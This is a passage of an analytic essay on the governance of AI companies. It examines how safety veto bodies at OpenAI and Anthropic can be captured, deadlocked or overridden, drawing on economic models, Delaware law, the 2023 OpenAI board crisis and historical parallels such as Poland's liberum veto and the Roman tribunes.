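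That challenge matters for AI developers because most of this research measures how well directors serve stockholders. A board that dismisses the chief executive whenever the shares fall is a good monitor by that standard, but it would also punish him for delaying a dangerous model. A loyal board could protect him during the delay. The studies are therefore good evidence that directors tend to side with the chief executive who was in office when they joined, but much weaker evidence about the effect on safety, which depends on what he wants to do.

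The measure also needs adjusting for companies with unusual boards. It classes Anthropic's board as almost entirely co-opted because Dario Amodei has led the company since it began, so nearly all the directors joined after him. But the trust chose four of the seven directors, so their joining after Amodei is little evidence that they owe him their seats. He influences the board indirectly, through trustees who must hear his views before they choose their successors. At OpenAI, Altman sits on the nonprofit board, which elects its own members and overlaps heavily with the company's board.

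### What silence pays

Money can capture a body even if management had no part in choosing its members. The standard model comes from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal version 1986). A principal owns the business, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent for the principal. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the agent's task was easy, which would let the principal demand more work for the same pay. The supervisor can't forge this proof but can hide it, so the agent offers him something in return for reporting that he found nothing.

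In a plain version of the model, let B be what silence pays the supervisor, w the reward he gets for reporting, p the chance that his silence comes to light, and F what exposure would cost him. He reports truthfully only if

w + pF > B.

In Tirole's model, the principal sets w, the supervisor's reward for producing proof, to at least what the agent would pay him to hide it. Companies rarely reward directors for stopping a product, so w is close to zero and the condition becomes pF > B, meaning that a director's expected loss from staying silent must exceed the gain from it.

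If a director holds $20 million of the company's stock and expects that raising a worrying test result would delay the release and cut the share price by 5%, staying silent saves her $1 million. With a 5% chance that anyone ever learns what she knew, exposure would have to cost her more than $20 million, her entire holding, before raising the result became the better financial choice. With a 50% chance, that threshold falls to $2 million. Courts defer to directors who seem loyal and careful, so most of that cost would have to come from damage to her reputation.

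A director who holds stock has a financial reason not to report the result, even though nobody has bribed her. In Tirole's model, the agent must find money for a bribe and trust the supervisor to keep the bargain secret, whereas stock rewards every director who holds it, legally and without management saying anything. An honest director may still report the result and accept the loss. The algebra shows only how much she would lose by doing so.

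A director's stock may give her no reason to keep quiet in two cases. If the price falls by 5% but recovers within three months, and she can't sell for a year, she loses nothing by speaking up. A harmful release may also lower the share price. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance of an accident that would halve the price, her expected loss from silence is $1 million, the same as her gain from it.

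Stock does this only for harm that comes back to the company. Suppose the accident would cost strangers $100 billion but lower the share price by only 10%. With the same one in ten chance of an accident, the strangers' expected loss is $10 billion and hers is $200,000. She still comes out $800,000 ahead by saying nothing. Veto bodies at AI developers exist to prevent this kind of harm, so paying their members in stock is a serious mistake.

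A supervisor can also avoid finding anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes agreeing with a supervisor to misreport what she found from paying her to stop looking. For a director, not looking is safer, because nobody can later prove that she hid a result she never asked to see. Delaware law also protects her if she relied in good faith on an officer's report. Minutes and emails that might expose a cover-up will seldom show that a director failed to ask a question.

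Members may also be swayed by positions they hope to get elsewhere later. Directors often want seats on other boards, and Levit and Malenko (2014), in *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance*, model how reputation affects their chances. In their model, a reputation for strictness helps when most boards are strict but hurts when most are friendly to management, so weak boards elsewhere make a director more lenient at her own company. AI has few boards to move to, and a member known for stopping a launch might not get another invitation from the industry. She might still get one from a university or a regulator, which some members would value more.

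### Keeping the information flowing

A veto body that relies on management for information has a reason to stay on good terms with it. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, explains why. Directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. If he tells them more, he gets better advice, but he also gives them grounds to overrule him. He therefore tells a tougher board less, so stockholders may do better with a friendlier one.

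A simplified version needs three quantities. Let A be the value to him of the board's advice, L his loss if the board overrules him, and t the chance that it will do so once it knows the facts. He tells the board only if

A > tL.

Suppose a chief executive gains 2 from the board's advice and loses 10 if the board overrules him. He will share the facts with any board that has less than a one-in-five chance of overruling him. A board that would overrule him one time in ten therefore gets all the facts and stops one plan in ten. If the board would overrule him four times in ten, he tells it nothing, and it stops no plans if it acts only on what he tells it.

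Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate whom the boss can overrule may withhold what he knows. Adams and Ferreira add that he may still share information to get useful advice. The head of an AI developer may expect little useful advice about models from a retired general or a former central banker on the safety committee, so he has little to lose by telling them nothing. A member who understands the technology can give better advice, but she is also more likely to notice what is wrong, so he may have reason to withhold information from her too.

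An executive who withholds facts from the committee bypasses it, but if members soften their judgement so that he keeps sharing facts, the committee has been captured. A committee chair might drop an awkward question because she needs the head of testing to take her calls next month. That makes her beholden to management, even if she owns no shares. She may be right to drop the question if it is minor and the calls are valuable. The danger is that she will judge every question minor compared with the whole relationship.

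The result depends on the chief executive deciding what the board sees. It is much weaker if the body can get the facts independently, or if a launch needs the body's approval and the body refuses when the chief executive withholds information. OpenAI's experience in 2023 fits the theory only loosely, because the executives who complained about Altman said that he misled colleagues as well as a tough board.

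### People who already agree

Capture through a shared outlook is the hardest kind to identify because nobody has to do anything improper. Hasan and Miah cite a 2002 study in which outside directors came mostly through "the old boys' network" and described the ideal outside director as someone much like themselves. A board that recruits this way may never hear certain objections, even if all its members are honest.

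Members of a veto body at an AI developer can share the company's outlook and still believe that AI is dangerous. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier. A trustee who accepts this has a reason to approve almost any release, because each delay helps less careful developers get ahead. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that Anthropic's first five trustees were largely aligned with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. That background probably made them more alert to danger than ordinary directors, but it may not have made them more likely to doubt the company's reason for existing.

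The test for capture misses this case. A trustee who owes management nothing, and who accepted the argument years before she met anyone at the company, would vote the same way regardless, so under the test, her agreement is honest. It is better to ask whether equally competent people would have objected if management had played no part in choosing them. If they often would, the body isn't working as a check, whether or not "capture" is the right word.

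### Google, DeepMind Health and Axon

Three technology companies have set up outside bodies whose end, or near end, happened in public. None of the three bodies could veto anything.

Google announced an eight-member external council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings for that year. Within days, one member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had withdrawn, and more than 2,000 employees had signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James. She was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the petition objected to her views on transgender people and immigrants. On 4 April, Google told Vox that it was ending the council, which had never met.

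Google abolished the council before anyone had time to capture it. The pressure came from staff, who objected to the council's members rather than to anything it might forbid. But Google could end the council in nine days because only the company's own announcement had created it.

The reviewers at DeepMind Health lasted longer. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was building an app called Streams to warn hospital staff about patients with kidney injury. In 2016 it asked a panel of outsiders, chaired by the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, to examine its health work and publish their findings. In their first report, the reviewers criticised the original agreement under which the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had shared records of about 1.6 million patients. Britain's data protection regulator separately found in 2017 that the trust had broken the law. In their 2018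 report, the reviewers pressed DeepMind to explain its relationship with Google's parent company and how it meant to make money.

In November 2018 DeepMind said that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. DeepMind explained that it had designed the panel for a British business, not a global one. The reviewers had publicly criticised the company that appointed them, so they don't appear to have been captured, and there is no evidence that DeepMind moved the team to escape their scrutiny. But they had asked how separate the health work would stay from Google, and the company settled that question through a reorganisation over which they had no say.

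Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside specialists. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In the spring of 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Then a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings, although board members had urged him not to. Nine of them resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

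This was a bypass, because the members had considered and rejected the idea. Their resignations had more effect than their vote, probably because resigning made the disagreement impossible to ignore. But members can resign only once, and those who leave can't review the next version of the project.

In all three cases the company could ignore or dissolve the body with little legal risk, so it had no need to capture it. By contrast, agreements with two attorneys general protect OpenAI's committee, and Anthropic's charter protects its trust. Management has more to gain from capturing a body that it can't easily avoid. Legal strength therefore doesn't protect a body from capture, and may make capture more likely.

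The threat of abolition can also lead to capture. Members who saw what happened at Google may decide that keeping a weak body is better than losing it over one objection. They might be right in any single case, but if they reason this way every time, they will never object to anything that management really wants.

### The argument that mission bodies yield to profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that, under these pressures, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably drift towards maximising profit despite their unusual structures. It takes the term "amoral drift" from a 2017 article by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small stockholders.

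In their account, a bidder offers to buy a responsible company and make it more profitable by polluting. Suppose a stockholder with 100 shares would gain $10 a share, or $1,000, by selling. The pollution would do $1 billion of harm, and she cares about it as much as if it were her own loss. But if there is only one chance in ten million that her decision settles the outcome, the harm counts for only $100 in that decision. She sells, and so does nearly everyone else. Directors who want to keep their seats expect this and start polluting before a bidder appears.

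OpenAI and Anthropic have largely blocked this route, since a bidder couldn't choose most of the directors at either company. The Harvard chapter argues that they have guarded against the wrong people and that the danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and also provide something the company can't do without.

The argument starts with a young AI company's need for rare engineers and enormous amounts of computing power. The company can't pay for them entirely in cash, so it pays partly in equity. An engineer paid only a salary might prefer a cautious employer that will still exist in ten years, but one with equity can gain far more from a risky success than she loses from a failure, especially since another AI company would quickly hire her. Ordinary stockholders who dislike the board's caution can only vote or sell, whereas engineers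 can stop working and a cloud provider can switch off the servers. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft did that.

The chapter's main evidence is Altman's dismissal, after which employees and Microsoft together defeated the board. The company valuation at which employees could sell their shares had almost tripled between two sales, from $29 billion to $80 billion. While Altman was out, outside investors considered writing their stakes down to zero.

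The chapter also argues that the threat of lawsuits pushes Anthropic's trustees towards approving releases. The stockholders who can enforce the trust in court might well sue trustees whose caution cost them money, but they would be very unlikely to sue trustees who let a dangerous and profitable model through.

Fried and Reiter call this general view the standard critique and add another reason for it, though they worry more about guardians doing too much. A company can measure profit and reward directors for it, but nobody can measure "benefit to humanity" well enough to pay for it, so the guardians of a mission have no financial incentive to stand firm.

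The most obvious objection is that OpenAI's board did not yield when it dismissed Altman. It used its strongest power against the wishes of nearly everyone with money in the company, and backed down only after they fought back. The episode is good evidence that staff paid in equity can defeat a board, but poor evidence that boards drift, unless the drift began afterwards, when directors who remembered the defeat had a reason to avoid another. The chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI.

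Employees also don't always push towards profit. Google's staff own a good deal of stock, yet more than 2,000 of them organised against their employer on a matter of principle. Their protest cost them little, however, because an advisory council hardly affects the share price. A fairer test would be a safety dispute in which the cautious side stood to lose a lot of money, but there is no clear example yet. The staff of an AI developer may also be its best-informed critics, and those who fear a model can put as much pressure on management as those who want to sell shares.

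Some of the chapter's facts have also changed since early 2025. It described private companies whose employees could seldom sell their shares, but Anthropic's staff will soon be able to sell freely. Employees who have sold most of their shares have less to lose from a delay, so the listing may eventually weaken equity's influence on them, though new grants will renew it. The chapter also suggests that the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees may be too short for them to become loyal to management or to feel like owners. But Neil Buddy Shah, one of the original trustees, is still serving and now chairs the trust.

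The prediction is also hard to prove wrong. If a developer releases a model quickly, that looks like drift. If it holds one back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, a sceptic can say that it was protecting its reputation or worried about a lawsuit. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a law class, makes the more modest claim that a company's legal form can give mission-minded people more freedom to choose but can't guarantee what they will choose. On that view, drift is possible but not inevitable, and it depends heavily on who the members are.

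If a veto body made its company give up a large and certain profit over the chief executive's objection, and was still in office with its powers intact a year later, that would count strongly against the prediction. No such case is publicly known at either company.

The chapter concludes that people who believe AI is a serious threat shouldn't leave the problem to private companies. That is sensible, but a weak veto body can still be useful. A body that stops one bad release in ten is better than nothing if everyone knows that it misses the other nine. It does harm when legislators or customers take its existence as proof that someone is in control. Captured bodies are especially likely to mislead them, because these bodies keep meeting and giving approval as if nothing were wrong.

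## Deadlock and the outcome when nobody agrees

A captured body approves whatever management wants. Even if its members are honest and well informed, a body can still deadlock, which happens when they disagree so evenly that no option gets the votes it needs.

From outside, a deadlock can look like a working veto. Suppose a committee of four must approve every release and needs three votes to act. If three members vote to refuse, the committee has made a decision and can give its reasons, and the executives can fix the fault and come back. If the members split two to two, no motion passes and the release is still blocked, but the committee has no agreed reason for the delay, so nobody can tell the executives what to fix.

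The committees at OpenAI and Anthropic could both tie in a vote. OpenAI's had four members when it became independent of management in 2024, and Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two.

### Why more vetoes mean less change

The usual theory of deadlock comes from political science. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compared how easily presidential and parliamentary systems can change policy. He used the term "veto player" for any person or group that must agree before policy can change. The "winset" is the set of options that all veto players prefer to the status quo. If the winset is empty, nothing changes.

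Suppose a company plans to hold a model back for four months, and each veto player prefers delays closer to its ideal length. The executives want no delay, so they would accept anything shorter than four months. The safety committee wants three months, so it would accept anything between two and four. If only these two must agree, they can settle on any delay between two and four months.

If the nonprofit's board is added to this example, and it prefers a six-month delay, it would accept only delays between four and eight months. The executives and the committee both reject delays in that range, so the four-month plan stands, although it is nobody's first choice.

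If the board had preferred a delay of two months, it would have accepted any delay shorter than four. That range includes every delay the other two could agree on, so the board's veto would have made no difference. In *Tsebelis veto players*, a summary of the theory, Brown calls such a player "absorbed" by another.

Tsebelis's main proposition generalises this example. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged but can never enlarge it, because anything that all n + 1 players accept is also acceptable to the original n. Moving the players' preferred outcomes further apart along the same line can't enlarge it either. Divisions within a group that decides by majority can enlarge it, because different majorities may form around different proposals, so a divided committee can be easier to satisfy than a single person with fixed views.

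The number of bodies with a veto at an AI developer is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to release a model. A trust, a board and a committee that all think alike restrain the executives about as much as one of them would, while a single new member with different views may restrain them far more.

A review published by the Independent Institute traces the basic idea behind Tsebelis's work back to a 1962 book by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, and cautions that many of Tsebelis's claims hold only under certain conditions. One such condition is that the players' preferred outcomes are taken as given. This matters for safety decisions because members of a safety committee may all want the same thing but disagree about whether a test result means danger. Another week of testing could end that kind of deadlock, but it would do little to settle a disagreement about how much risk is worth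 taking.

### The default outcome

The default outcome is whatever happens if the body doesn't decide. Tsebelis mostly uses the term "status quo" but says that "default solution" is the better general term, because indecision doesn't always preserve the existing situation. If a company's contract for computing power ends in June and its directors can't agree on a new one, the default outcome is that the company loses its computing power.

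Changing the default in the example changes who has to persuade whom. If the company releases the model at once unless everyone agrees to a delay, the executives already have what they want, and the committee and the board can't get any delay. If the default is a twelve-month wait, all three would accept any shorter delay, and the executives have to bargain for one.

Even then, the executives may do well if only they can make proposals. Brown calls a player who can make take-it-or-leave-it offers the agenda setter. If the default is a twelve-month delay, the executives could offer a delay of one week. The committee would accept it, and so would the board, because one week is slightly closer than twelve months to the six months the board prefers. A cautious default helps the cautious side much less if the other side knows how badly the cautious side wants to avoid that default.

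The people whom the default favours also gain from every postponed meeting and every request for one more paper.

| Decision | What happens if nobody agrees | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| A release that needs approval | The model waits | Members who want more testing |
| A release that goes ahead unless the body objects | The company releases the model | Executives |
| Withdrawing a released model | The model stays in use | Executives |
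| Dismissing the chief executive | He stays | The chief executive |
| Electing a director | The seat stays empty | Whoever would lose votes to the new director |

OpenAI hasn't published which release rule its committee works under, so outsiders can't tell whether a tied vote would block a release or allow it. Requiring approval for releases protects the public only until launch. If the same members later split over whether to withdraw the model, people keep using it.

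Delaying a release can also be unsafe. If the new model would replace one with a known flaw, a tied vote keeps the flawed model in service.

### How many objections should stop a release?

The voting rule determines how often a body stops dangerous releases and how often it stops safe ones. Suppose four members review each release. Each spots a real hazard with probability 0.6 and raises a false alarm about a safe model with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

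If one objection is enough to halt a release, a hazard gets through only when all four members miss it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 3%, so the committee stops 97% of hazardous releases. The chance that all four raise no objection to a safe model is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%, so the committee also stops 34% of safe releases.

| Objections needed to halt a release | Hazardous releases stopped | Safe releases stopped |
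|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 34% |
| Two | 82% | 5% |
| Three | 48% | 0.4% |

Requiring a second objection removes most of the false alarms and still catches four hazards out of five. Whether that is better than requiring only one depends on how common hazards are and how much harm they do. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 releases are hazardous. Halting a release on one objection instead of two would stop about 8 more hazardous releases and 277 more safe ones. That is worth doing if letting a hazard through does more than about 36 times as much harm as halting a safe release.

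That ratio is probably too high for an ordinary software fault, but it may be far too low for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. A rule that blocks a third of safe launches would then be right. But executives who lose that many launches to one member's doubts will try to bypass the committee or replace the member.

The figures also depend heavily on the members making independent judgements. In practice they read the same test report, hear the same briefing from the same executives and talk to each other before they vote. Suppose the hazard is missing from the report in three cases out of ten, and each member spots it six times out of seven when it is included. Each member still has an overall chance of 0.6 of spotting the hazard, but the committee now catches 70% of hazards if one objection is enough, 69% if it takes two and 63% if it takes three. No voting rule can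 do better than 70%, because all four members miss any hazard that isn't in the report.

Members can also share false alarms. If one badly drawn chart alarms everyone at once, the strict rules lose much of their advantage in avoiding false alarms. In the extreme case, where all four members always react the same way, the committee stops 60% of hazards and 10% of safe releases under every rule, the same as a single member would.

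This makes separate sources of information more valuable than extra members. One member who can talk to the testers herself may add more than three who read the same summary. Asking members to write down their views before discussion would also help, though it can't restore a result the report left out.

### One deputy against a parliament

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a large state governed by its nobles under an elected king, had an extreme form of the one-objection rule. Under the *liberum veto* ("free veto"), any deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could end the session and cancel every law it had already passed by calling out "Nie pozwalam!" ("I do not allow!").

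The rule came from a belief that all nobles were equal. Each deputy spoke for a regional assembly of nobles, so outvoting even one region seemed to violate its rights. At first an objection struck down only the law in question, and the other deputies often persuaded or frightened the objector into giving way. From the mid-seventeenth century, deputies treated all the laws of a session as a whole, so an objection to one struck down all of them.

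Historians usually date the first decisive use of the liberum veto to 1652, when a deputy named Władysław Siciński vetoed an extension of the session beyond its legal time limit. He blocked only the extension, but this set a dangerous precedent. Later parliaments at first sometimes overruled such objections, then gradually accepted them. In 1669 Adam Olizar, a deputy from Kyiv, broke up a Sejm in Kraków before it had finished its business. In 1688 a Sejm collapsed before it had elected its presiding officer.

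Of about 150 parliaments between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch blamed the veto for 32 of these, about a fifth of all the parliaments. Failures became more common over time. The veto wrecked half the sessions under John III Sobieski, who reigned from 1674 to 1696. Under his successor, Augustus II, 8 of 18 sessions passed laws, and in the thirty years or so around the reign of Augustus III, only one did.

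Some of this would have happened without any plot. If a hundred deputies each have a 1% chance of objecting, all of them stay silent only 37% of the time. But the liberum veto also made obstruction very cheap to buy, because a foreign power that wanted to stop a reform had to bribe only the cheapest deputy, instead of about half the chamber as under majority rule. Russia and Prussia used this to keep the Commonwealth weak. Their bribes don't count as capture, since the veto was supposed to restrain the king and the majority, and Russia and Prussia were outsiders. They liked the default outcome, in which the Commonwealth raised no new taxes and reformed nothing.

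A similar danger could arise at an AI developer where a single member of a veto body can halt a release. A competitor three months behind would gain from any objection, sincere or not. There is no sign that anyone has tried to bribe a member to object.

The nobles could get round the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league that decided by majority, and holding the Sejm under its rules. Sometimes all the members joined so that nobody could use the veto. Reforms in the 1760s also allowed majority votes on most economic and tax matters, but conservatives with foreign support defended the veto, and laws passed in 1768 helped to preserve it. A confederated Sejm abolished it in the constitution of 3 May 1791.

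In 1793 another confederated Sejm, meeting at Grodno under pressure from Russia and Prussia, used the same procedure to undo the constitution and ratify the second partition of the country. Two years later the Commonwealth ceased to exist. A procedure for breaking deadlocks helps whoever can control it, and the override of Anthropic's trust has the same problem.

Historians broadly agree that Poland's liberum veto did serious damage. Piotr Wandycz called it the "sinister symbol of old Polish anarchy". The political scientist Grzegorz Ekiert argues that it produced anarchy, exposed the state to invasion and ultimately led to the state's collapse. Dalibor Roháč, also a political scientist, instead emphasises that it limited the king and helped to make religious tolerance and constitutional government normal in Poland while religious hatred and despotism devastated much of Europe.

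These views are partly compatible, because a rule can protect people from their own government and leave them defenceless against foreign ones. By Jędruch's count, 21 of the 53 failed parliaments failed for reasons other than the veto, which is a reason not to blame it for everything. The partitions that followed its abolition don't show that the veto was harmless, because two years was too little time to rebuild a state. Perhaps the best evidence that it mattered is that the neighbours who wanted a weak Commonwealth paid to have the veto used and opposed its repeal.

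Companies have tried milder forms of veto. Until the early 1990s, IBM had a procedure called "non-concur" that let any department head object to a company-wide strategy that didn't suit the department. The dispute then went up the hierarchy, often for months, and the departments came to behave like separate fiefdoms. Louis Gerstner, whom IBM brought in to revive the company, abolished the procedure. He could do so because, as chief executive, he had authority over everyone who could object.

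### OpenAI's empty seats

No one had authority over OpenAI's board in 2023, and it became deadlocked over its own membership. According to *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (Albergotti, 2023), the board shrank from nine directors to six in the months after March, when Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left. Hoffman said publicly that he was going voluntarily to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest over Inflection AI, a competitor he had co-founded, but he was privately unhappy because Altman had insisted that he leave. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, also left that year.

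Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* notes that three employees and three outsiders remained on the board. With all six voting, a majority needed four, so neither group could appoint a director without a vote from the other. Albergotti reports that Altman had been trying for months to add people, but the seats stayed empty. Filling a vacancy had been much easier in 2021. Holden Karnofsky resigned that autumn, and Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* finds that Toner had replaced him on the published list of directors by November. Loeber thinks Karnofsky probably chose her.

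The empty seats let four directors remove Altman as chief executive in November. Four votes were a majority on a board of six, but a board of nine would have required five. Albergotti thinks Hoffman might also have had the stature to stop the move. If so, Altman weakened his own position by pushing Hoffman out and then failing to get anyone else appointed.

A board that is deadlocked over new members may start to fight over removing existing ones. Altman tried to have Toner removed over her research paper. One of his stated concerns was that regulators might read a director's criticism as a sign of deeper problems while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. That concern may have been sincere, but her removal would also have broken the tie in his favour, as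 the writer Gwern argued.

The idea that the directors voted in blocs is inferred from who sat on the board, and it was wrong about the one vote that outsiders know about. Sutskever was an employee, but his responsibilities had been cut in October, and he took his complaints to the outside directors. When a lawyer asked him under oath why he hadn't sent his memo to the whole board, he said he had been having the discussions with the independent directors, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. The deadlock ended because Sutskever changed sides, without the two groups reaching an agreement, and the new majority of four directors dismissed Altman.

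This roughly fits another of Tsebelis's predictions, that where many vetoes make policy hard to change, governments fall in parliamentary systems and entire regimes may fall in presidential ones. OpenAI's directors couldn't change the board gradually, so tension grew until they tried to replace the chief executive. One company is weak evidence for a theory about states, and the directors had other reasons to act.

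Anthropic's trust has also had empty seats, though nobody has shown that disagreement among the trustees caused them. A deadlock over a board seat would be more dangerous. If one of the trust's four directors resigned and the trustees couldn't agree on a successor, the board would have three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. The trust's directors could no longer dismiss Amodei or forbid a release by themselves. By default, Amodei would stay and the release would go ahead, so a tie between trustees could suspend the trust's main power without anyone trying to weaken it.

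### What a court can do

Under section 226 of Delaware's corporation law (FindLaw, *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226*), any stockholder may ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian, who takes charge of the company to keep it running. One ground is that the stockholders are so divided that they have failed to replace directors whose terms have ended. Another is that the directors are so divided that the board can't reach the vote it needs. In that case, the applicant must also show that the stockholders can't end the division and that it is causing or threatens to cause irreparable injury to the business.

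The closest precedent for unfilled seats involves a family company described in FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election of Quorum*. Its stockholders split in 1998 and elected no directors, so the nine existing directors stayed on. The five outsiders left during 1999, leaving only four siblings from the family. Two of them then refused to attend that year's annual meeting, which the company cancelled, and the other two asked the court to appoint a custodian.

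Courts are reluctant to intervene in a deadlock. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Custodians* (2022) warns that applicants for a receiver, whose powers are similar to a custodian's, generally have to show that the deadlock has lasted a long time and that nothing less drastic would end it. In December 2014 the court refused to appoint an interim custodian for TransPerfect, a translation company, although both its two-person board and its stockholders were deadlocked, as the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company* (2014) reports. By the following September, the court had ordered the sale of the company in the same litigation, even though it was solvent and quite profitable, according to Delaware Business Court Insider's *Chancery Orders Sale of Solvent Company to Resolve Board Deadlock* (2015).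 Owners who can't agree may therefore lose the company, but only after months in court, which is too slow to settle a dispute about next week's release.

OpenAI's board in 2023 would have been a poor candidate for a custodian. The nonprofit had no stockholders to apply, although the statute covers charities without stock and requires the applicant to send a copy of the application to Delaware's attorney general within a week. It would also have been hard to prove that the board's split was causing irreparable injury, because the company was growing fast while the board seats were empty.

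The companies' present structures make the remedy even less likely. If the directors of OpenAI's operating company split, the Foundation can replace them, and Anthropic's trust can do the same with its four directors. A court would probably have a reason to act only if the Foundation's own board or the trustees were also deadlocked. Even then, it is unclear whether a dispute among Anthropic's trustees would count, because section 226 refers to stockholders who are divided among themselves and the trust is a single stockholder.

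Injury to the business is also part of the statute's test. An investor losing revenue while a finished model sits unreleased could show this fairly easily, but someone who fears the model would harm the public could show it only if that harm would also hurt the company.

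## Open conflict between a veto holder and an executive

In an open conflict, one side refuses to obey a decision because it no longer accepts the other's right to make it, and each seeks outside support. This is harder for a court to resolve than a deadlock, which it can end by giving someone the power to decide. For example, a safety committee might forbid a launch, and the chief executive might tell the engineers to go ahead, arguing that the committee has exceeded its powers. The outcome then depends mostly on whom the engineers obey.

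A veto forbids an action but does not physically prevent it. *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2017) describes an institution as a game with some possible moves removed, and points out that people sometimes make the forbidden moves anyway. In 1890 the Democratic minority in the US House of Representatives was blocking business by refusing to answer the roll call, which left the House short of a quorum. The Speaker, Thomas Brackett Reed, told the clerk to count them as present. The rules gave him no such power, but the Republican majority backed him and wrote the practice into the rules several weeks later.

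### Why people obey a veto

A ruler has nobody above him to enforce the limits on his power. Weingast (1997) argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that these limits must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that the ruler does better by respecting them than by breaking them. He does better if enough citizens would resist a breach, but resisting alone is dangerous, so each citizen has to guess what the others will do.

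*The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) starts with a society of one sovereign and two citizens. The same setting can describe a company in which either of two engineering teams could launch a model alone. If the chief executive orders both teams to release a model that the committee has forbidden, the launch fails only if both refuse. If one team refuses, the other launches the model and the refusers lose their jobs.

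In this illustration, each team gains 5 if the veto holds. A team that refuses loses 1 if the other team also refuses, and 6 if it doesn't. The first number in each cell is the first team's payoff.

| | Second team refuses | Second team obeys |
|---|---|---|
| First team refuses | 4, 4 | −6, 0 |
| First team obeys | 0, −6 | 0, 0 |

If p is the chance that the other team refuses, a team does better by refusing only if

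4p − 6(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be above 0.6. Both teams may want the veto to hold and still launch the model, because each expects the other to do it.

A clear, public rule can change what the teams expect of each other. If the committee's powers are vague, there may be only a 70% chance that the second team sees the order as a breach, and an 80% chance that it acts on that view if it does. The first team then puts the chance of a joint refusal at 56%, and it obeys. If a clear rule raises the chance that the second team recognises a breach to 95%, the chance of a joint refusal rises to 76%, and the first team refuses. The second team can work this out too, which makes it more willing to refuse.

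Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, say that people who punish breaches without a central authority need a clear, open and stable shared standard of what is punishable. OpenAI has a problem by that test because its safety committee's approval right is in an unpublished contract. Unless employees have seen the contract internally, they may be unable to tell whether a disputed launch breaks it.

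A chief executive can also divide the teams. If he promises the second team a bonus worth 5 once the model is out, that team gains more by obeying than the 4 it would get from a successful joint refusal. The first team knows this, so it obeys too. Weingast (1997) argues that such asymmetries between citizens are a main reason they struggle to defend their rights together. A clear rule helps much less when people want different things than when they are only unsure what the others will do.

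Leaders sometimes have reason to accept a body that could bring them down. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a ruler who needs captains to fight off challengers and is tempted to stop paying them once he has won. Let R be his yearly income and W what he pays the captains in total. Challengers arrive at a rate λ, he survives each one with probability p, and δ is the rate at which he discounts the future. Between challenges, keeping his promises is worth

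(R − W) / (δ + λ − λp).

If the leader cheats one captain and the others hear about it, they all abandon him. He then keeps his whole income, but only until the next challenger arrives. The income he collects until then is worth R / (δ + λ), where R is his annual income, δ is the discount rate and λ is the average number of challengers per year. With an income of 100, a discount rate of 5%, a challenger every ten years on average and even odds in each fight when the captains support him, he does better to keep his promises as long as the captains cost him less than a third of his income.

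This works only if the captains talk to each other. If each deals with the ruler alone, a ruler who cheats one captain loses only that captain's support, so he can't credibly promise to keep a large force. Myerson concludes that a strong leader needs a court or council where his supporters can judge him together. A founder who wants to hire researchers worried about safety is in a similar position. They may not believe his promises unless a body can hold him to them and the researchers would find out if he overrode that body.

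### The Roman tribunes

By tradition, Rome's tribunes of the plebs date from 494 BC, when the plebeians, the citizens outside the old aristocracy, walked out of the city in a dispute over debt and came back after winning the right to their own officers. In the later Republic they elected ten tribunes a year. As with the liberum veto, one objection was enough, so a single tribune could block a bill, a decree of the Senate or an act of a consul, one of the two annual heads of government.

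A tribune had no troops and had to object in person. The plebeians protected him by swearing to treat anyone who harmed a tribune as accursed, which meant that anybody could kill the offender. This oath made tribunes sacrosanct. It worked much like the clear rule in the example, because everyone could recognise an attack on a tribune and knew how the others had sworn to respond.

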